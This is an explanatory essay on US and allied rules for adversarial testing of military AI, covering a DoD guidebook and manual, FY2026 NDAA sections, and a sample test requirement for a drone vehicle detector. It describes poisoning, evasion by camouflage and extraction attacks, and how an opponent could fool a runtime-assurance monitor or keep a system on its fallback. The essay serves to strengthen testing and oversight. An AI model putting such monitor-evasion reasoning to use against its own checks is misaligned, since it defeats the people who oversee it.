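How thoroughly an army tests its AI against attack depends partly on which documents its testers must follow. In the United States, Congress passes laws that bind the Department of Defense. The department also writes its own directives, instructions and manuals, which bind its staff, though its leaders can amend or waive them. Its guidebooks are only advice. According to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, instructions and manuals cover what the department requires, and guidebooks cover how to do it. The most detailed American advice on adversarial testing is in a guidebook, so programmes don't have to follow it.

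### The 2025 guidebook on developmental testing

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns government test teams that a standard test plan can make AI look more predictable than it is. Testers usually measure performance at a limited number of points and assume that it changes smoothly in between. That assumption is reasonable for an aircraft's fuel consumption, but a vehicle detector might work from heights of 50 and 100 metres and fail at 70, where a pattern painted to fool it appears at the size its designer intended.

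The department therefore advises teams to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to search for the worst case by using each test result to choose the next test, much as an adaptive attacker does. The available search tools need an approved simulator, which can be slow and expensive to build. The guidebook also repeats a recommendation from the Pentagon's AI office to choose test cases from a threat model, but it does not supply a threat model and warns that developing one usually takes considerable expertise and money.

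The department wants testers to check that training data are correctly labelled and have not been poisoned, then to check separately that the data suit the mission. It recommends a *data card*, which records where the data came from, why they were collected and how developers changed them. Internal policy already required such checks, but when the guidebook came out the department had issued no official guidance on how to do them.

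*Formal methods* use mathematics to prove that software has a stated property. The Department of Defense values them because they can cover cases that no test would reach, but it acknowledges their limits. The tool it cites as a success verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons, which is far smaller than a language model. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. For a vehicle detector, the more basic problem is that nobody can define mathematically what counts as a picture of a launcher. A proof can therefore show only that the detector's answers are stable, as robustness certificates do for image classifiers.

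The department's other safeguard is *runtime assurance*. The system runs its AI model alongside a simpler, more dependable alternative, and a monitor continually selects which one to use. The monitor might check whether the input differs from everything in the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would alter the model's answer. For a drone, the alternative could be an operator who watches the unmarked video. The department wants testers to verify that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that switching happens in time and that the alternative can do the job.

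Runtime assurance probably works better against strange patterns than against good concealment. If a net makes a launcher look like part of a hedge, the monitor receives an ordinary picture of a hedge, and nothing triggers it to intervene. An opponent could also scatter odd patterns across the countryside to keep the system on its weaker fallback. The tests on the department's list would reveal these problems only if someone played the opponent.

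The guidebook sets no numerical pass mark in its discussion of performance, robustness and requirements. It says testers can help each programme set minimum levels that fit its mission. A single figure for the whole department would make little sense, because missing a launcher has different consequences from missing an invoice. However, a programme under time pressure can choose a figure that its system already meets.

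### The manual on operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is internal policy with stronger wording. It governs operational testing and *live fire* testing, which traditionally means shooting at a vehicle to see whether it and its crew survive. For AI, the manual requires live fire testing to include data poisoning, interrogation (querying a system to get information out of it), evasion and extraction.

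The manual's glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which describes an ordinary use of AI rather than the theft of a model through queries. The context makes it fairly clear that the term refers to theft, but a supplier could meet the definition without testing for it. The glossary defines evasion broadly enough to cover any deliberate attempt to deceive the system, so testers may use camouflage such as nets and mud as well as computed patterns.

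The department also requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, which must exclude all training examples and include unfamiliar conditions. This stops a supplier from tuning its model to the test, but stored images cannot reproduce an opponent who adapts. The manual lists performance under adversarial attack only as something that tests of the model itself "may include".

Programme managers must decide what will trigger new tests after fielding, which matters for a detector that developers retrain every few weeks. Like the guidebook, the manual lets each programme set its own required metrics. It also excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, so it does not require prompt injection tests for the language models in Maven.

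### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets defence policy. President Trump signed the version for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, and three of its sections deal with the security and assessment of the Pentagon's AI.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a department-wide security policy for AI. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, tampering, data leakage, supply-chain attacks, and model files that run hostile code when opened. It must also include standards for testing.

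*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) orders the Department of Defense to create a security framework that contractors will have to follow, covering data poisoning, insider threats, counterfeit parts and theft. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems and must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must also weigh the framework's security benefits against any slowdown in AI development.

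Evasion is missing from both lists, and neither section mentions camouflage or adversarial patches. Section 1513 covers "adversarial tampering" with AI systems, but an artillery crew that paints its own launcher does not tamper with an AI system. The word "poisoning" also appears in section 1513, although a Congressional Research Service summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), places data poisoning under section 1512. The department could add evasion to its policy, since the list in section 1512 is not exhaustive. As written, both sections mainly concern attackers who can reach a network, a supplier or a model's text input.

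*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) creates a team to write a standard method for assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures. The department must then assess every major AI system. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or other departmental functions, and be tied to an information system whose failure would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies, but the user minimum excludes a specialised drone detector with 300 operators, however important its task.

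| Due | Section | What the department must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | 1533 | Set up the assessment team |
| 16 June 2026 | 1512 | Develop and implement the security policy |
| 16 June 2026 | 1513 | Update Congress on the contractor framework |
| 31 August 2026 | 1512 | Report to Congress on its current AI security practices |
| 1 January 2027 | 1533 | Name the organisations that will lead on each type of AI application |
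| 1 June 2027 | 1533 | Finish the assessment method |
| 1 January 2028 | 1533 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| No date | 1513 | Develop the framework and write it into contracts |

The intelligence agencies have separate instructions. The Congressional Research Service reports that section 6603 calls for testing standards that evaluate AI models for performance, safety, fairness, lawfulness and several other qualities. The list doesn't name resistance to attack, but it does include "trustworthiness", which could cover it. Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

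### What had arrived by December 2026

Four of the deadlines had passed by early December 2026. The security policy, the June update and the August report do not appear to be public. For the update and the report, this is weak evidence of delay, because the law requires the department to send them to congressional committees, not to publish them. It is somewhat stronger evidence for the policy, which would be harder to keep from the public because it binds thousands of staff and contractors.

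Congress wanted the section 1513 framework to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information. But the department has suspended CMMC's second phase, due on 10 November, while a task force reviews the scheme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the department did so partly because companies had difficulty meeting the standards already in force. Officials were still reviewing a large volume of industry comments in September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*.

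The suspension affects some attacks much more than others. Certification could make it harder for an intruder to steal a detector's parameters or alter its training images, but it does not affect whether the detector can recognise a painted launcher.

The Department of Defense has made progress on some of its own documents. It completed a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025). The AI guidebook had left cyber risks specific to AI for later guidance on cyber testing. In March 2026, the department issued a manual on cyber developmental testing (Jamison, 2026).

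The 2027 defence authorisation act was still a bill on 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released its negotiated text. The House released its own version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two had not been reconciled. The research and testing part of the House bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on improving an alternative test pathway for selected programmes, which could affect how fast they reach the field. Another section would set up a trial of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems.

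None of the headings in that part of the bill mentions AI incident reporting. It could appear elsewhere, since the 2026 act put most of its AI provisions in a separate title on cyberspace. Section 1513 already requires the contractor framework to include procedures for reporting incidents. A separate Senate bill from October would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

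### Speed, waivers and the test office

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for the newest models within 30 days of release and treats testing and certification as possible obstacles to rapid fielding. It created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board cannot waive section 1512, which is statutory, but it could presumably waive the manual, which contains the department's clearest order to test AI against evasion and poisoning.

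The office that wrote the manual has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number. Its director also approves exceptions to the manual for the programmes the office oversees. However, according to the Congressional Research Service, section 1507 of the 2026 act stops the department from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a certification. The House bill for 2027 has a section on the office's deputy directors and on access to its annual reports.

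Supporters of speed argue that delay leads to deaths, because troops go without a useful tool while the tests run. A model version that passes a year-long test may also be too outdated for anyone to want to field it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the "lagging pace" of buying new technology among the weaknesses that military operations in 2026 exposed, though it does not single out testing as the cause.

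The case for testing first is that a bad system can be worse than none. A crew that trusts a detector may stop searching the video themselves, which makes a launcher the detector misses safer than it would be with no detector. Early mistakes are also expensive, and the Department of Defense attributes some of its costliest acquisition failures to poor early studies of whether the technology could do the job.

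The two sides disagree less if testing does not delay the system. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, and CNAS (2025) proposes adapting test-safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because their risk to human life differs from that of crewed systems. Either change would save time without cutting any attacks from the test, whereas a waiver drops the test altogether. The board that grants waivers exists to remove delays, and it would make better decisions if it first had to ask how long the adversarial part of the test would take.

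### Allied practice

Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. Like the American manual, it is internal policy. It relies heavily on accountability, with named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry, and leaves project teams to work out how much robustness their system needs. Somebody therefore has to sign for the risk, but if the testing is poor, their approval is weak evidence that the system is robust.

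NATO announced in February 2023 that its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board would develop a certification standard for responsible AI, to help companies and institutions show that their projects respected international law and the alliance's values. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO still treated alliance-wide testing as something to be built. Certification could spare allies from repeating the same tests on a shared detector. A robustness certificate would have to specify the attacker and terrain used in the test. If a detector passed in the Nevada desert against a red team with no copy of the model, Finland would learn little about how it would perform in Finnish forests or against an opponent who had captured a drone carrying the model.

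### Could a tester write a test from these documents?

To write an adversarial test, a tester needs to know who the attacker is, how many attempts the attacker gets and what result counts as a pass.

| Document | Attacker | Attempts | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense guidebook | Advises testers to use a threat model | Not set | Each programme decides |
| Department of Defense manual | Lists types of attack, not who makes them | Not set | Each programme decides |
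| U.S. Congress, section 1512 | Lists threats, mostly through software and suppliers | Not set | Orders testing standards |
| U.S. Congress, section 1513 | Gives priority to systems that cyber attackers most want | Not set | None |
| U.S. Congress, section 1533 | Not set | Not set | Orders performance standards by June 2027 |

Even together, these documents don't give a tester enough to derive a complete test. The most serious gap is the missing number of attempts, because a red team allowed to try one pattern and a red team allowed to try a thousand can reach opposite conclusions about the same detector. It would be unfair to expect a law to contain this number, and NIST's taxonomy does not contain it either. DARPA's SABER programme measures how well a red team does, but it was not designed to approve systems. The programme that buys the detector has to set the number, and the manual already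 gives it the authority to do so.

### A testable requirement for a vehicle detector

A weak requirement might say that the detector "shall be robust to adversarial attack", or that it shall find vehicles as well as a human analyst. The Department of Defense warns against comparisons of the second kind, because people vary and the comparison might mean the best analyst or the average one. For the hypothetical artillery brigade that wants to hide its launchers from a drone, a better requirement would be:

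> For each covering the red team puts on a launcher, the detector shall mark the launcher for at least one continuous second in at least 28 of 30 passes. It shall raise no more than two false alarms per flying hour.

The requirement needs conditions attached, and most of them come directly from the brigade's threat model. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | What the contract would specify |
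|---|---|
| Knowledge | An older version of the detector and the name of its base model |
| Preparation | One month for a few specialists |
| Cost | $300 and two hours per launcher |
| Attempts | Twelve designs, of which the red team flies the best three |
| Feedback | Unlimited on the older version, none from the current one |
| Flights | Agreed ranges of height, angle, light and weather, spread over several days |
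| Comparison | 30 passes over a launcher with no covering |

The one-second rule excludes the flickering boxes that made analysts in Somalia abandon Maven. The limit on false alarms stops the supplier from passing with a detector that marks every bush. The guidebook similarly warns that if a contract for a chemical-weapons alarm rewards only detection, the alarm may go off so often that troops cannot use it.

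The number of passes follows from how much risk each side will accept. If the detector misses a covered launcher on a share *p* of passes, the chance that it survives *n* passes with no more than *c* misses is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose the army wants to reject a detector that misses 20 per cent of passes with at least one of the three coverings, and to accept one that misses only 2 per cent with each covering.

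| Rule for each covering | Total passes | Chance of accepting the bad detector | Chance of accepting the good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in 14 | 42 | At most 4.4% | 43% |
| At most one in 22 | 66 | At most 4.8% | 80% |
| At most two in 30 | 90 | At most 4.4% | 94% |

All three rules protect the army about equally well. The first looks the toughest and requires the fewest flights, but it would reject a good detector more than half the time, and suppliers would rightly object. The calculation assumes that passes are independent, so 30 flights along the same track on one sunny afternoon would provide much less evidence than 30 spread over a week.

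Each covering needs its own limit on the miss rate because the brigade will use whichever covering works best. If one covering hid the launcher on half of all passes and the other two never did, the average miss rate would be 17 per cent. That would meet a 20 per cent limit on the average, even though the brigade could hide its launchers half the time.

Some coverings will hide a launcher so well that even an analyst who studies the recorded video without time pressure cannot find it. The contract should leave those drone passes out of the supplier's score, because the software is not at fault. The army should still record them, because finding the launcher may require radar or a different drone.

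The contract would also have to specify when the test result stops being valid. After each retraining, the army could fly the most successful covering again, which takes 30 passes. The army needs a separate requirement for attacks by an intelligence service with a login to the contractor's test server, one that assumes more knowledge, more money and feedback from the current detector. It should keep these details out of public tender documents. The guidebook notes that requests for proposals can reveal gaps in a system to adversaries, and recommends classified versions where necessary.

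At 20 minutes per pass, the 90 attacked passes and the 30 over an uncovered launcher would take 40 flying hours, or about a week in good weather. The red team's month of preparation need not add to the schedule, because the team works from an older version of the detector and can start while the supplier is finishing the new one.
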